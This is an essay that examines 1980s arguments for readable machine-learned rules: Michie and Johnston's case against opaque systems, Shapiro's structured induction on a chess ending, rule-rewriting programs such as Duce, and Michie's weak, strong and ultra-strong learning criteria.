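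Some experts at the time wanted to automate air traffic control further to remove human uncertainty. This is an obvious alternative to making the system readable if the human supervisor is the weak point. Michie and Johnston replied that something will always go wrong eventually, and a person will then have to step in. Their reply is strong as long as that person can do something useful in the time available, but a readable explanation comes too late if a fault leaves only a second or two.

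The military example supports the argument least, though it sounds the most frightening. Over eight months in 1979 and 1980, the North American air defence centre in Colorado issued three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack. An operator caused the first by loading an exercise tape. A faulty chip caused the second, and the third was apparently a deliberate attempt to reproduce the second. All three were called off within minutes. Michie and Johnston conclude that if a system reports twenty approaching missiles, the officer in charge must be able to ask it for the basis for that warning.

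The officer should be able to ask, but the system had received false data, and a readable system with the same data would have clearly explained an attack that was not happening. An explanation would help only if it traced the reports to their source, so that the officer could check whether they came from a real sensor or from a tape. Michie and Johnston ask for something similar when they say people should be able to refute a system's decisions as well as understand them.

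### The argument from loss of control

Michie and Johnston thought the danger extended far beyond single accidents. They proposed that a society's mastery of its surroundings depends on the ratio of its power to comprehend and control them to their complexity. Technology raises both. They thought comprehension had grown faster for most of history, but that complexity overtook it in the industrial countries sometime in the 1970s. They blamed this in large part for the economic stagnation of the time.

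They also described a distant future in which computer networks run whole cities. The networks for traffic, banking and medicine exchange information directly, and the cities bargain with one another over things like the water supply. Each person understands only a tiny part of the system, and eventually nobody can even follow the documentation. People lose control without any machine rebelling, because they can no longer tell what the machines are doing or why.

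Michie and Johnston worried most about what they called the "ultra-clever" machine, which does its task very efficiently but in a way that nobody can follow. They expected it to cause trouble sooner than the "ultra-intelligent machine" that I. J. Good and Edward Fredkin had speculated about, which would keep improving itself until it was far cleverer than people. Economic pressure would produce ultra-clever machines, since each buyer wants the most performance for the money.

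This part of the argument is much weaker than the steel mill example. Michie and Johnston give no way to measure comprehension or complexity, so nobody can check whether one overtook the other in the 1970s, and economists had many other explanations for stagnation. Michie and Johnston also predicted that if designers carried on as before, the computers of the 1990s would become unusable. Computers did become far more complex, and far more people used them. One reason is that most people don't need to understand a computer to use it, which Michie and Johnston partly accepted. They wrote that opacity had never done any harm in tasks of low to middling complexity, and that a manager with a program that schedules work well has no particular desire to know how it does it.

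They therefore limited the demand to tasks so difficult that people and machines have to solve them together, and tasks on which lives or the management of the economy depend. They expected that governments might one day refuse to certify a system for these tasks if nobody could understand its strategies, just as governments already refuse to certify cars that give off poisonous fumes.

Michie and Johnston insisted that designers build readability in from the start. Adding a friendly display to an opaque program, they wrote, would be like handing out powerful telescopes to people in Dover who want to see the Eiffel Tower. Better telescopes wouldn't help, because the curvature of the earth blocks the view. They even suggested that factory robots should signal to each other in synthesised speech instead of by radio, so that a human supervisor could listen. Researchers at Edinburgh had shown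 that this was feasible.

The consultants at Hoogovens asked only that operators be put in closer touch with the process and have displays that helped them understand the computer's decisions. This might have been enough there, because the programs were based on engineering models that somebody understood and could explain. It would not have been enough for Thompson's table, because nobody, including Thompson, had an explanation to display.

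### Opaque machines that work, and opaque experts

Michie and Johnston partly accept the obvious objection, which they call "technomorphic", that machines and brains are good at different things, so the best method for one will seldom be the best for the other. A meteorologist, for example, can't solve partial differential equations mentally but should still use them to forecast the weather. Michie and Johnston agree that this view is right about how to get the most out of a machine, but they think it wrongly treats the machine's efficiency as the only thing that counts.

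Vlaanderen (1994), in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*, reached a similar position but was less hostile to the machine's own methods. She noted that tools usually don't resemble the human actions they replace, and nobody thinks of a hammer as an artificial fist. But people interact with an expert system constantly, both while building it and while using it, so she thought it had to handle information in a way compatible with theirs. On this view, the need for readability depends on how much people and the system interact, and a program that runs by itself could use any method that works.

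Michie and Johnston wrote that performance "must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency", and they thought the sacrifice acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper and people do not. By Van Emden and Vellino's cost argument, there might be no sacrifice at all, at least in their idealised market. Michie and Johnston's reasoning holds if the readable program is merely slower or needs more memory, since the owner can buy a bigger computer, but not if the readable program makes more mistakes. If a hospital has an opaque program that saves more patients than a readable one, cheaper hardware would not save the patients who die because the hospital uses the readable one.

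Michie and Johnston's answer to this case, as far as they had one, is about whether people will use the program. They mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain its conclusions. Doctors kept using it only because of pressure from higher authority, despite what Michie and Johnston call its potential to save lives. A less accurate program that doctors trust could do more good than a more accurate one they don't use.

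Whether a readable program gives better results than a more accurate opaque one depends on how often doctors follow each. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors alone are right in 80 cases out of 100, an opaque program in 92, and a readable one in 88. If the doctors always follow the readable program, they get 88 right. If they follow the opaque one in half of the cases, chosen without regard to difficulty, they get only 86 right, but if they follow it in three quarters, they get 89. Michie and Johnston give neither accuracy figures nor rates of use for the abdominal pain program, so we cannot tell which program would have served those doctors better. Another possible solution is to make doctors use an opaque program, as the hospital authorities in their example did.

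The other objection is that human experts are opaque too, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Patients rely on surgeons who can't fully explain their judgement, and Berliner and Day probably couldn't have written down everything they knew about the ending. Shapiro and Michie wanted programs to learn from examples because experts have this difficulty.

Michie and Johnston come closest to an answer when they compare a machine with a policeman directing traffic. If the policeman is drunk or mad, other people can usually tell, even without knowing how he makes his decisions. A computer that has gone wrong gives no such signs and may go on issuing orders exactly as before. This difference is real, but it doesn't by itself call for readable rules. An independent check on the results could give supervisors the sign of failure they lack, and it would catch some mistakes that a policeman's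 sober appearance would not reveal.

A human expert also differs from an opaque machine in being able to take responsibility. Michie and Johnston imagine a doctor facing a malpractice suit who can only tell the court that the box told him to do it. A surgeon who can't fully explain a decision can at least appear in court, answer questions and take the blame. An expert system that displays its reasoning would let the court examine its advice, though someone would still have to decide whether the doctor who accepted the advice or the people who built the system were at fault.

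## How were induced rules made readable in the 1980s?

Shapiro addressed the problem of opaque trees by dividing a problem into parts before giving ID3 any examples. In structured induction, which he developed with his Edinburgh colleague Tim Niblett, an expert names the parts and ID3 learns a small tree for each one. Each finished tree then serves as a single attribute in the tree above it. Shapiro took the idea from ordinary programming, in which people split a large task into procedures and write each one separately.

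### Nine small trees

The main trial was the ending with a white pawn on a7 against a rook, with White to move. The method has five steps:

1. The expert lists the properties that matter most for the verdict.
2. A programmer decides which of these a computer can test directly. Each of the others becomes a subproblem with its own list of properties, and this continues until the programmer can code everything at the bottom.
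3. Starting at the bottom, the expert supplies positions with the right answer for one subproblem, and ID3 induces a tree from them.
4. The expert looks for positions that the tree gets wrong, and ID3 builds a new tree that takes them into account. If two positions have the same attribute values but need different answers, the expert and the programmer have to change an attribute or add one.
5. The finished tree gets a name and becomes an attribute one level up.

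Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* describes how to get the list of properties in step 1. The interviewer shows the expert one position after another and asks which properties they need to know to judge it. The list eventually stops growing, typically at about half a dozen properties for any one position.

In this ending the properties are mostly kinds of delay. One of them is the skewer, the rook's check along a line that the white king shares with the new queen. In a delayed skewer, the rook must first give a different check that drives the king onto such a line. The complete solution has nine trees on four levels:

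| Level | Question that the tree answers | Tests | Positions that reach it | Answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the position won for White? | 5 | 209,718 | 129,825 |
| 2 | Is there a simple delay to queening the pawn? | 5 | 188,327 | 43,663 |
| 3 | Is there a delay because Black threatens mate? | 5 | 188,327 | 821 |
| 3 | Is there a delay because the white king is on a8? | 4 | 187,506 | 3,152 |
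| 3 | Is there a delay because the white king is in check? | 7 | 184,354 | 32,698 |
| 4 | Can Black soon attack the queening square? | 5 | 30,714 | 27,677 |
| 3 | Is there a delay because of a double attack? | 6 | 151,656 | 6,962 |
| 4 | Can Black take advantage of a possible skewer? | 6 | 6,584 | 6,094 |
| 2 | Is there a good delayed skewer threat? | 6 | 108,535 | 101 |

This is the tree at the top level, with its attributes written out:

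```
White can safely capture the rook
    yes: won
    no:  there is a simple delay to queening
             yes: not won
             no:  a black piece controls the queening square
                      yes: not won
                      no:  White is in stalemate
                               yes: not won
                               no:  there is a good delayed skewer threat

yes: not won

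no:  won
```

In English, the rule is that White wins if it can safely capture the rook. Otherwise White wins unless there is a simple delay, a black piece controls the queening square, White has no legal move, or Black threatens a delayed skewer. A separate tree, just as short, defines what counts as a simple delay.

The last two tests decide very few positions. Without them, people would have only three tests to remember, and the tree would be wrong about 149 positions, or 0.07 per cent. Shapiro considered a similar trade-off for king and pawn against king. One of his trees for that ending, which decides whether the pawn can reach the last rank without help, had 17 nodes. Leaving out two attributes for special cases reduced it to 13, and it was still right 99.998 per cent of the time. He suggested that a compact rule might be more useful for harder problems, and that people could deal with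 the exceptions in some other way.

Altogether the nine trees have 108 nodes, more than the average of 95.6 for the 50 trees that ID3 grew without the division. Some tests appear in several of the small trees. The test of whether White can safely capture the rook is redundant the second time it appears, because the top tree has already dealt with every position in which the answer is yes. If the structured solution is easier to read despite having more nodes, the reason is that it comes in small pieces with meaningful names.

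### How much of the work did people do?

Shapiro and the two Illinois students, Gordon and Schoppers, worked out the first division of this ending in about four person-weeks. None of the three was a strong chess player, and Shapiro knew nothing about the ending when he started. Michie later wrote that a chess master had named the eight concepts below the top level, but six of the eight are already in the students' report, one of them under a different name.

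Kopec, who was a master, came in afterwards and supplied batches of positions chosen to break the rule. Shapiro had no database for this ending yet, so he saved the trees at each stage and checked them later:

| Stage | Examples so far | Positions wrong out of 209,718 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

The four stages took ten person-weeks, and six of those went on the last 1 per cent of positions. Once the database was ready, Shapiro corrected the remaining 15 errors in under two hours. The comparison also exposed a mistake in the database. It listed a position as won, although White's only way to take the rook and keep enough force to win leads to stalemate.

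Shapiro found that 61 examples were enough to rebuild all nine trees, whereas ID3 needed about 175 to learn a single correct tree for the undivided problem. The figure of 61 somewhat understates the number needed in practice, because the experts had supplied 325 different examples and could not have known in advance which ones would be necessary.

Shapiro also tried to measure how much the division itself contributed. The 66 trees grown from the same 61 examples without it averaged 72.1 per cent correct. He converted this result into bits, using the entropy formula that ID3 uses to choose its tests. About 62 per cent of the positions are won, so without a rule the uncertainty about the verdict is 0.959 bits per position. A perfect rule removes all of it. These trees removed 0.151 bits on average, and Shapiro credited the other 0.808 bits, or 84 per cent of the classifying power, to the division.

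This percentage depends a lot on how it is calculated. The best of the 66 trees removed 0.410 bits, which would leave 57 per cent for the division. If accuracy is measured instead, a perfect rule gains 38 percentage points over always answering "won", and the average tree gained ten, which leaves about 73 per cent of the gain for the division. Shapiro also conceded that ID3 may work less well with 36 attributes at once than with seven.

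In another way, the 84 per cent figure underestimates what people contributed, because people had also designed the attributes that both kinds of tree used. Robert Reinke and Daniel Fraisl, students at Illinois, used the method on two closely related problems. They wrote in a report included in Shapiro's thesis that in many cases they could tell what a tree should look like before they ran ID3. They then used the program more to find faulty attributes than to learn a rule.

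The top tree makes this plausible. Someone who has listed four things that stop White from winning hardly needs a program to combine them into a rule. Michie thought that experts can list the tests they need but cannot say how they combine the results, so induction has to do that part. That may be true of other problems, but it is hard to see in a tree like this one. ID3 made a more modest contribution by showing the experts at once when their examples contradicted one another or their attributes left something out.

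The extra human work did not make the rule much slower. Shapiro compared memory multiplied by processing time, which was on average 15.5 per cent lower for the trees without the division. For king and pawn against king, the structured solution was faster, taking 19.1 milliseconds per position against an average of 23.9 for the 128 unstructured trees, although 36 of those trees were more efficient.

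### A program that comments on its own decisions

Michie suggested that the program also print a commentary while it works. In Shapiro's version, which he called self-commenting, every attribute and subproblem has a question, and every possible result has an answer. The program prints the question before it evaluates the attribute and prints the answer afterwards, indented to show the level.

Shapiro's example has the white king on g8, the black king on c7 and the black rook on d4. If White promotes the pawn to a queen, White does not win, because the rook gives check on d8, between the white king and the queen. The black king protects the rook there, so if the queen takes the rook, the black king takes the queen. If the white king moves instead, the rook takes the queen.

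The full commentary on this position contains 19 questions. The first is whether the position is won for White, but the answer comes at the end, after the program has gone through stalemate, delayed skewers, mate threats and several other things that don't apply. A reader has to keep the unanswered questions in mind and use the indentation to match each one with its answer.

Shapiro drafted two other versions by rearranging the text. One starts from the test that settled the matter and works upwards to the verdict. The other follows a suggestion by Ivan Bratko and also omits every test that made no difference to the result. It gives four facts as the reason:

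- The black king controls the square from which the rook will give check.
- The new queen does not attack the black king.
- The black king is not in the rook's way.
- The white king is on the edge of the board, but not on a8.

From these it concludes that a double attack causes a good delay, so there is a simple delay to queening and the position is therefore not won. This is close to what a player would say. However, Shapiro had not yet written the software to turn the full commentary into this form automatically.

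The full commentary helped the expert find faults by showing which attribute had given the wrong answer. Shapiro reported that errors as subtle as the last 15 had previously taken about 20 times as long to correct. Part of the improvement must have come from the database, though, since it gave him a complete list of the errors for the first time.

This kind of commentary is less helpful when the verdict holds by default. In 108,434 positions, White wins because none of the listed obstacles is present, so the commentary can only list the obstacles that are absent. Reinke and Fraisl had the same problem with a set of trees for deciding whether Black wins. When the verdict was that Black does not win, the commentary rarely explained why, and the experts were sometimes unsure whether the program's reasoning was correct.

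### No more than seven tests in a row

All nine trees in the a7 ending are linear, meaning that at most one answer to each test leads to another test and the other answers give a verdict. A person can therefore read each tree from top to bottom as a list, without having to remember which branch they are on. Shapiro concluded that people can process a decision tree in their heads if it is linear and has no more than about seven tests.

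Shapiro's experiments could not have shown this, because he had adopted the limit of seven beforehand as a rule of thumb. When the tree for double attacks needed too many attributes, he split it in two. Michie and Johnston list seven items as the capacity of human short-term memory, so the limit was a sensible guess. But Shapiro did not check whether people could still follow a linear tree of 12 tests or a branching tree of seven.

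Shapiro's work on king and pawn against king comes closest to a comparison. The small trees there were also linear, but one had eight tests and another had ten. Shapiro found these trees less understandable, but he blamed the attributes rather than the length. He and Niblett had a database from the start, and they often altered an attribute just to remove a single error, which left some attributes "cumbersome and internally opaque". In the a7 ending, there was no database to fit the attributes to. Each attribute had to match what the expert meant by it, because the expert would later have to say what was wrong with it.

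Shapiro's second rule of thumb was that the code for each attribute should fit on one screen. The code that decided whether Black could soon attack the queening square grew to 55 lines, so he turned it into a subproblem with five attributes of its own. This raised the total to 61 lines, but none of the five attributes took more than 21, and he thought the result was easier to understand.

In 1982 and 1983, Michie specified a programming language, CDL-1 (Concept Description Language 1), with the limits on trees built in. It accepts only what he called concept expressions, whose form is meant to ensure that a person can understand them and apply them mentally. Bratko wrote an interpreter for these expressions and a program that generates only valid ones. Stephen Muggleton, another of Shapiro's colleagues, wrote a compiler.

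A language like this can stop an induction program from producing a large, tangled tree, but it doesn't ensure that the attributes mean anything to the reader. A list of seven tests on the patched-up attributes from king and pawn against king would have an acceptable form, even though Shapiro blamed those attributes for making the trees hard to understand.

### Evidence from readers

Very little evidence from readers supported any of this. Shapiro describes directly asking a reader only once, when he showed Kopec the three versions of the commentary for the single position with the rook on d4 and asked for his opinion. Kopec clearly preferred the shortest version, which he thought would probably be fully adequate for an expert user, and liked the full commentary least. But Kopec had helped build the rule, and Shapiro did not ask whether he could use it on a new position.

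Shapiro graded structured trees "excellent" when an expert had supplied the examples and "good" when the examples came from a database, on the same scale where the unstructured trees were "poor". Michie added that endgame specialists who questioned the system felt they were dealing with a "sophisticated and resourceful mentality" that knew more about the ending than they did. He does not say how many specialists there were or what they learned, and a player could get the same impression from losing to a database.

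How people used the rules is better evidence that they were readable. Shapiro started with no knowledge of the ending, but wrote that by the later stages he could discuss it with Kopec as an equal. Reinke and Fraisl reused most of his subproblems for an ending with the pawn on b7, and in about two weeks they had a rule that was 94.8 per cent correct. They could hardly have adapted his division of the problem without understanding it.

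But these people had spent weeks choosing attributes and looking for counterexamples, and they may have learned as much from this as from the finished trees. Shapiro also turned the nine trees into a tutorial manual that he thought could help teach the ending, but he reports no results from anyone who learned from it.

According to Michie, structured induction drew little attention in universities but found a niche in industry and finance around the world, where a large system might contain a hundred or more small trees. He mentions a loan officer who was reluctant to generalise but happy to discuss particular clients and what had happened to their loans. An expert like that can still supply examples for induction. Commercial use suggests that companies found such rules manageable, but it doesn't show how well anyone understood them or whether seven tests was the right limit.

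### Turning branches into separate rules

Structured induction needs somebody who can divide the problem, and for some problems there may be nobody who can. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, looked for such a person among chess grandmasters, using the ending of king and two bishops against king and queen. They took one of the longest winning lines from a database and asked thirteen grandmasters to break it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private. If even grandmasters cannot name the parts of a problem, a program has to find the parts itself or work without them.

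In 1987 Quinlan published a method for turning a finished decision tree into a set of if-then rules. Each branch of the tree becomes a separate rule. The method then tests whether each condition in a rule affects the classification, using the training examples that satisfy the rule's other conditions. If the difference could easily be due to chance, the method removes the condition. Finally, it discards rules that the set as a whole does not need. Quinlan reported that the remaining rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases.

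The tree for "accept if *a* and *b*, or if *c* and *d*" shows why this helps. Three of its branches end in "accept":

- *a* is true and *b* is true.
- *a* is true, *b* is false, *c* is true and *d* is true.
- *a* is false, *c* is true and *d* is true.

When *c* and *d* are both true, the verdict is "accept" regardless of *a* and *b*. Dropping the conditions on *a* and *b* from the last two branches therefore turns them into the same rule. This leaves the two short rules that the tree had spread across its branches.

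Like Cendrowska's PRISM, Quinlan's method removes conditions that are only there because a decision tree has to test some attribute first. It does this without an expert's help, but it cannot add an idea that the attributes lack. All of the meaning comes from the person who chose the attributes.

### Duce and the expert who names things

Muggleton went further with Duce, also published in 1987. Duce starts with a set of if-then rules, which can be just the training examples written out as rules, and looks for ways to rewrite them with fewer symbols. One way is to name a group of conditions that recurs.

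Suppose three rules each have four conditions and a conclusion, and all share the conditions *a*, *b* and *c*. Together they take 15 symbols. Duce can propose a new concept that is true whenever *a*, *b* and *c* are all true. Defining it takes four symbols, and each original rule now needs only three: the new concept, its own remaining condition and its conclusion. The total falls to 13. The saving grows with the number of rules that share the conditions, and with only two such rules there is none.

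A recurring group of conditions may be an idea that experts already use, or it may be an accident of the examples. Duce cannot distinguish the two, so it shows the group to an expert, who can reject it or accept and name it. The expert must also approve any other rewriting steps that make the rules cover cases outside the examples. In structured induction, Shapiro's experts had to think of the parts of the problem themselves, while an expert working with Duce only has to recognise a useful part.

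Muggleton tried Duce on Shapiro's a7 ending, with Bratko as the chess expert. Bratko found the concepts it proposed meaningful, so the program had divided the ending in a way that a person could accept. Michie and Hayes-Michie called Duce and its successor, Cigol, the "first fully successful algorithms for automatic structuring". They were describing results from their own project, and "automatic" is too strong a word for a program that depends on an expert's answers. The ending was also an easy test in one respect, because its attributes came from people who were already thinking in terms of particular kinds of delay, so related attributes were likely to appear together.

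The expert's role also makes it hard to judge how good the proposals were. An expert may accept a concept and give it a sensible name because the concept is natural, or because a clever player can find some sense in almost any group of chess conditions. A fairer test would be to mix the program's proposals with random groups of conditions and see whether the expert could tell them apart.

### Attributes made by subtraction

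A program can also invent attributes without asking anyone. Michie describes an experiment in which he and Michael Bain tried this on a much simpler chess problem. The only pieces on the board are the two kings and a white rook, and the program has to learn which positions are illegal with White to move. A position is illegal if the two kings are next to each other, if two pieces are on the same square, or if the rook already attacks the black king, since Black could not have left its king in check.

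The program received each position as six numbers, the file and rank of each piece. About two thirds of the positions are legal, so calling every position legal is right 67 per cent of the time. Trees grown from 700 examples did no better. People who looked at the raw numbers for several hours found no pattern either, although Jane Mitchell, a professional statistician, worked out the complete rule in two days.

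Michie and Bain then had the computer calculate the difference between each pair of the six numbers, which gave 15 new attributes. With these, the same tree-growing program classified about 98 per cent of new positions correctly. The differences help because a tree that has only the original six numbers can't compare two of them directly, which was also the problem with Bloomfield's points on a line. If the rook's file minus the black king's file is zero, the two pieces are on the same file. If the kings differ by no more than one in both file and rank, they are touching or on the same square.

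However, the new trees had 40 to 50 nodes, and Michie considered them opaque. The rule is short in words, but it consists of several alternative reasons why a position may be illegal, and trees tend to express alternatives by repeating parts of their structure. More comparisons are needed for the exception where the white king blocks the rook's attack. The machine-made attributes also had no names. Nine of the 15 differences compare a file with a rank, and most of those correspond to nothing a chess player would think about.

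Cigol produced more readable results than the tree program. It is an inductive logic programming (ILP) program, which means that it learns if-then statements about relations between things. Trained on five sets of 100 positions each, it produced rules that Michie described as short, clear and explicit, though incomplete. The best of the five sets of rules classified 91 per cent of positions correctly. The tree program was more accurate, but it also had seven times as many examples.

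Machine-made attributes can be easy to understand. Michie's other example is a puzzle in which a program has to find out what distinguishes eastbound toy trains from westbound ones. Peter Turney of Canada's National Research Council entered a tree-growing program that combined 28 simple properties of a car into 1,199 attributes of a whole train. One of these is whether a U-shaped car comes somewhere in front of a car with a peaked roof. Nobody had to think of that attribute, but anyone can understand it, because people had already named the shapes, the roofs and the relation "in front of". In the king-and-rook problem, people had supplied only coordinates, and subtracting them produced attributes without names, so the reader has to work out that a difference of zero means the rook is giving check.

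## What do weak, strong and ultra-strong learning mean?

Michie proposed three grades of machine learning in 1988, when most researchers defined learning by improved performance alone. Weak learning requires only that a program perform better. Strong learning also requires the program to state what it has learned in symbols, and ultra-strong learning further requires that people be able to use that statement.

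### Learning as improved performance

*Models of Learning Systems* (1978) describes learning in control engineering as estimating the unknown values in a mathematical structure that the designer had chosen to represent the system under study. A typical measure of success was the mean square error, the average of the squared mistakes. Nobody needed to read the estimated values as long as the system stayed stable and reliable.

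In 1983 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined learning more broadly, as any change in a system that lets it do better the next time it attempts the same task or another task from the same population. Paul Scott argued in *Learning* the same year that this definition is both too broad and too narrow. A man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better, but he hasn't learned anything by changing it. Scott also told his readers that he was born on a Tuesday, which taught them something even though it is hard to think of a task it would help them with.

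Simon's supporters could reply that useless facts should not count. Scott answered that nobody can tell at the time which facts are useless. A visitor to an unfamiliar town may happen to notice the public library, and knowing its location is useless until somebody asks them the way there.

Scott's other example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Training against weak opponents taught it to beat them but made it worse at beating strong ones. Under Simon's definition, the same games would count as learning when the program faced weak opponents but not when it faced strong ones.

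Scott preferred to define learning as "the organization of experience". Under this definition, a system learns if it builds a representation of its past interactions with its environment that it can later retrieve and interpret. The definition does not mention performance, and only the system itself has to be able to interpret the representation. Scott's objection therefore supports Michie's view that performance is not enough, but not the demand for readable rules.

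Scott also answered a question from Simon that bears more directly on that demand. Simon asked why we should make computers learn instead of programming them, since people take years to pass on their expertise but one program can copy another's knowledge. Scott replied that experts cannot write down much of what they know, so a machine may have to acquire it by experience before there is anything to copy. This is a good reason for machines to learn, but not for what they learn to be readable, because a machine can copy a table of meaningless numbers as easily as a readable rule. Readability matters only if the knowledge also has to reach people, who cannot copy it.

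### Michalski's comprehensibility postulate

Ryszard Michalski, whose program had induced the soybean rules, argued for readable results in "A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning" (1983). Under his "comprehensibility postulate", a program should produce symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might give after observing the same things. A reader should be able to understand each component as a single chunk and put it directly into natural language.

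As a practical guide, Michalski suggested that a component should have fewer than about five conditions joined by "and", at most one level of brackets, and no recursion (no definition should refer to itself). He accepted that people might dispute the exact numbers.

### Michie's three criteria

Michie set out his criteria in "Machine Learning in the Next Five Years", a paper for the European Working Session on Learning in 1988. In words close to his own, they are:

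- **Weak:** the system uses sample data to generate an updated basis for improved performance on later data.
- **Strong:** the system meets the weak criterion and can also communicate its internal updates in explicit symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** the system meets the strong criterion, and the symbolic form in which it communicates its updates is operationally effective as well as explicit.

"Operationally effective" means that people can apply the statement as well as read it. Michie had already named intelligibility to users as an aim in 1982, but an operational test is stricter, because people may believe they understand a rule and still get the next case wrong. The weak criterion is close to Simon's definition, but it excludes the razor blade because the improvement has to come from data.

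A rule can meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion without satisfying Michalski's postulate. Suppose a program found a short rule for when the defender in a queen-against-rook ending should separate the king from the rook. Players learn never to do this, so the rule would hardly resemble an expert's description. If they could still learn the rule and defend better with it, it would meet Michie's criterion. His criterion therefore leaves more room for a machine to teach experts something new. Michalski's postulate is easier to check, because a researcher can largely do so by reading the program's output, without recruiting anyone for a trial.

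### A later addition

Recent accounts of ultra-strong learning usually compare how people perform with and without the system's teaching. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) write that the system must teach its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the data alone. They attribute this requirement to Michie, as does *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018).

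The comparison with self-learning seems to be a later addition to Michie's criterion. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues about their own trials, summarises his requirement as an increase in human performance after people study the machine's hypotheses. The slides do not mention people who study only the data. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, cite Michie for the three grades but a later study by Ute Schmid and others for the comparison.

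Ai and colleagues express the comparison as a subtraction:

*E*ₑₓ = *τ*ₑₓ − *τ*ₕ

Here *τ*ₕ is the average score of people who briefly study some examples and then answer new cases without looking at the examples again, and *τ*ₑₓ is the average score of a similar group who study the machine's output instead. The machine can qualify as ultra-strong only if *τ*ₑₓ is higher than *τ*ₕ and statistical tests support the difference.

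The addition changes which rules qualify. The umbrella tree has only three attributes and is easy to read and apply, so it meets Michie's criterion. But most people could probably work out the same rule from the five examples, so both groups would score close to 100 per cent, and the tree would fail the later criterion because the difference was so small. On a difficult task, a rule could pass even though people still made many mistakes with it, for example if they got 50 per cent of cases right after studying the data and 60 per cent after studying the machine's rule. The comparison measures how much a rule helps people, which doesn't necessarily show that they have understood it.

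*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* is another restatement that changes the criteria. It sets the standard at "joint performance", which could mean the score of the person and the machine working together. A person who understood nothing could then score highly by copying the machine's answers. This reading is probably not the intended one, because the same passage also requires the user to understand the hypotheses, but a trial that measured only the joint score would not show whether the person had understood them or just copied the answers.

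Ai and colleagues allow the machine's output to take any form, and they count earlier successes with text and images as well as logic programs. They still describe ultra-strong learning as building on strong learning, but a system that taught people well with pictures and never stated anything in symbols would score well on their formula.

*Learning to Play* (2026) turns Michie's grades of learning into grades of AI. Its definition of "strong AI" requires hypotheses and explanations but does not mention symbols. The term can be confused with John Searle's better-known use of "strong AI" for the unrelated claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

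### Three solutions to one chess ending

Shapiro's chess ending with a white pawn on a7 against a rook is convenient for comparing the grades because it has two very different induced solutions, both free of errors. One is the ordinary ID3 tree, which has about 95 nodes, and the other is the structured solution, which has nine small trees.

A third solution could be a small neural network. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. With Shapiro's 36 attributes as inputs, 20 units in the middle and one unit for the verdict, the network has 36 × 20 + 20 = 740 weights. Training adjusts these weights until the verdicts are mostly right.

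| | Weak | Strong | Ultra-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Yes, if it does well on new positions | No, as most authors read the criterion | Very unlikely |
| ID3 tree | Yes | Yes | Possibly on paper, doubtful from memory |
| Nine structured trees | Yes | Yes | Plausible after long study, but nobody has tested it |

The strong criterion separates the network from the two sets of trees but does not separate the trees from each other, because both sets are explicit. They also have similar numbers of tests. If every test has two answers, the large tree's 95 nodes consist of 47 tests and 48 verdicts, while the nine small trees have 49 tests in total. Michalski's postulate does distinguish the two sets, because the large tree lacks the structure of an expert's description. Its individual tests are easy to put into words, but their order has no meaning in chess.

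The ultra-strong criterion should also separate them, but only if players cannot look at the trees while they play, because anyone who knows the game can follow even the large tree on paper. Ai and colleagues do not let people look at the material again. Under that rule, hardly anyone could memorise the large tree's 47 tests in one brief study, and the 49 structured tests would also be too many. A fair trial would need several lessons, perhaps one for each small tree, and would have to give players who studied the large tree the same amount of time.

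### What counts as explicit

It is not obvious why the network should fail the strong criterion, since its weights are numbers and numerals are symbols. Morel (2018), in *Refinement Type Directed Search for Meta-Interpretive Learning of Higher-Order Logic Programs*, gives the usual reason, that weights have no ready interpretation. He counts programs in a programming language as strong because both machines and people can understand what they mean. But anyone can write the network as a short program followed by a list of 740 numbers. That program has a definite meaning, yet it would be no easier to understand than the network.

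Even a very short program can be hard to understand. Morel's survey of programs that generate other programs includes some that find clever sequences of two to four machine instructions, whose workings are not obvious until someone explains them. One well-known trick tests whether a positive whole number is a power of two by comparing it in binary with the number one below it. If the two numbers have no 1 in the same place, the original number is a power of two. For example, 8 is 1000 and 7 is 0111, which have no 1 in the same place, so 8 is a power of two. 12 is not, because 12 is 1100 and 11 is 1011, and both begin with a 1.

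Most people can apply this rule at once without seeing why it works. It works because subtracting one changes the last 1 to a 0 and the 0s after it to 1s, but leaves any earlier digits alone. A power of two has only one 1, so no position has a 1 both before and after the subtraction. The rule is operationally effective even without this explanation, and Michie's ultra-strong criterion, taken literally, does not exclude rules that people can use without understanding them.

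BOXES, one of Michie's own early programs, is a borderline case for the strong criterion. It learned to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. At first it chose its actions at random and failed within seconds, but after learning it could keep the pole up for half an hour or more. Michie described its knowledge as a set of separate production rules, each linking a situation to an action. BOXES could presumably have printed them all, which would make it a strong learner. But the situations were fixed in advance, and the program learned only which action to take in each. The printout would state explicitly what to do in each situation, without giving any reasons.

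Expressing a learned hypothesis as a logic program does not guarantee that people can understand it. Ai (2020) reports in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that people given one kind of symbolic theory performed worse than people who had learned without help. Researchers in logic programming sometimes overlook this problem, as when Dyoub and colleagues write that learned hypotheses are logic programs and "so they are comprehensible by humans".

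The best defence of the strong criterion is the more modest claim that an explicit rule gives people something to work on, even if it is not yet readable. Dyoub and colleagues mention that people can analyse and adjust such rules, and Quinlan's method for turning the branches of a decision tree into separate rules works only because the tree's conditions are explicit. On this view, strong learning makes a readable result possible but does not guarantee one. To make the strong criterion guarantee more, a researcher could add Michalski's requirement that each component translate directly into natural language, which the network's weights would clearly fail.

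### Who the reader is

Whether a program counts as ultra-strong depends on the reader as well as the machine. Shapiro's nine trees might teach a club chess player a great deal but mean nothing to someone who doesn't know what a skewer is. It therefore seems odd to call the program itself ultra-strong or not, since it is the same program for both readers.

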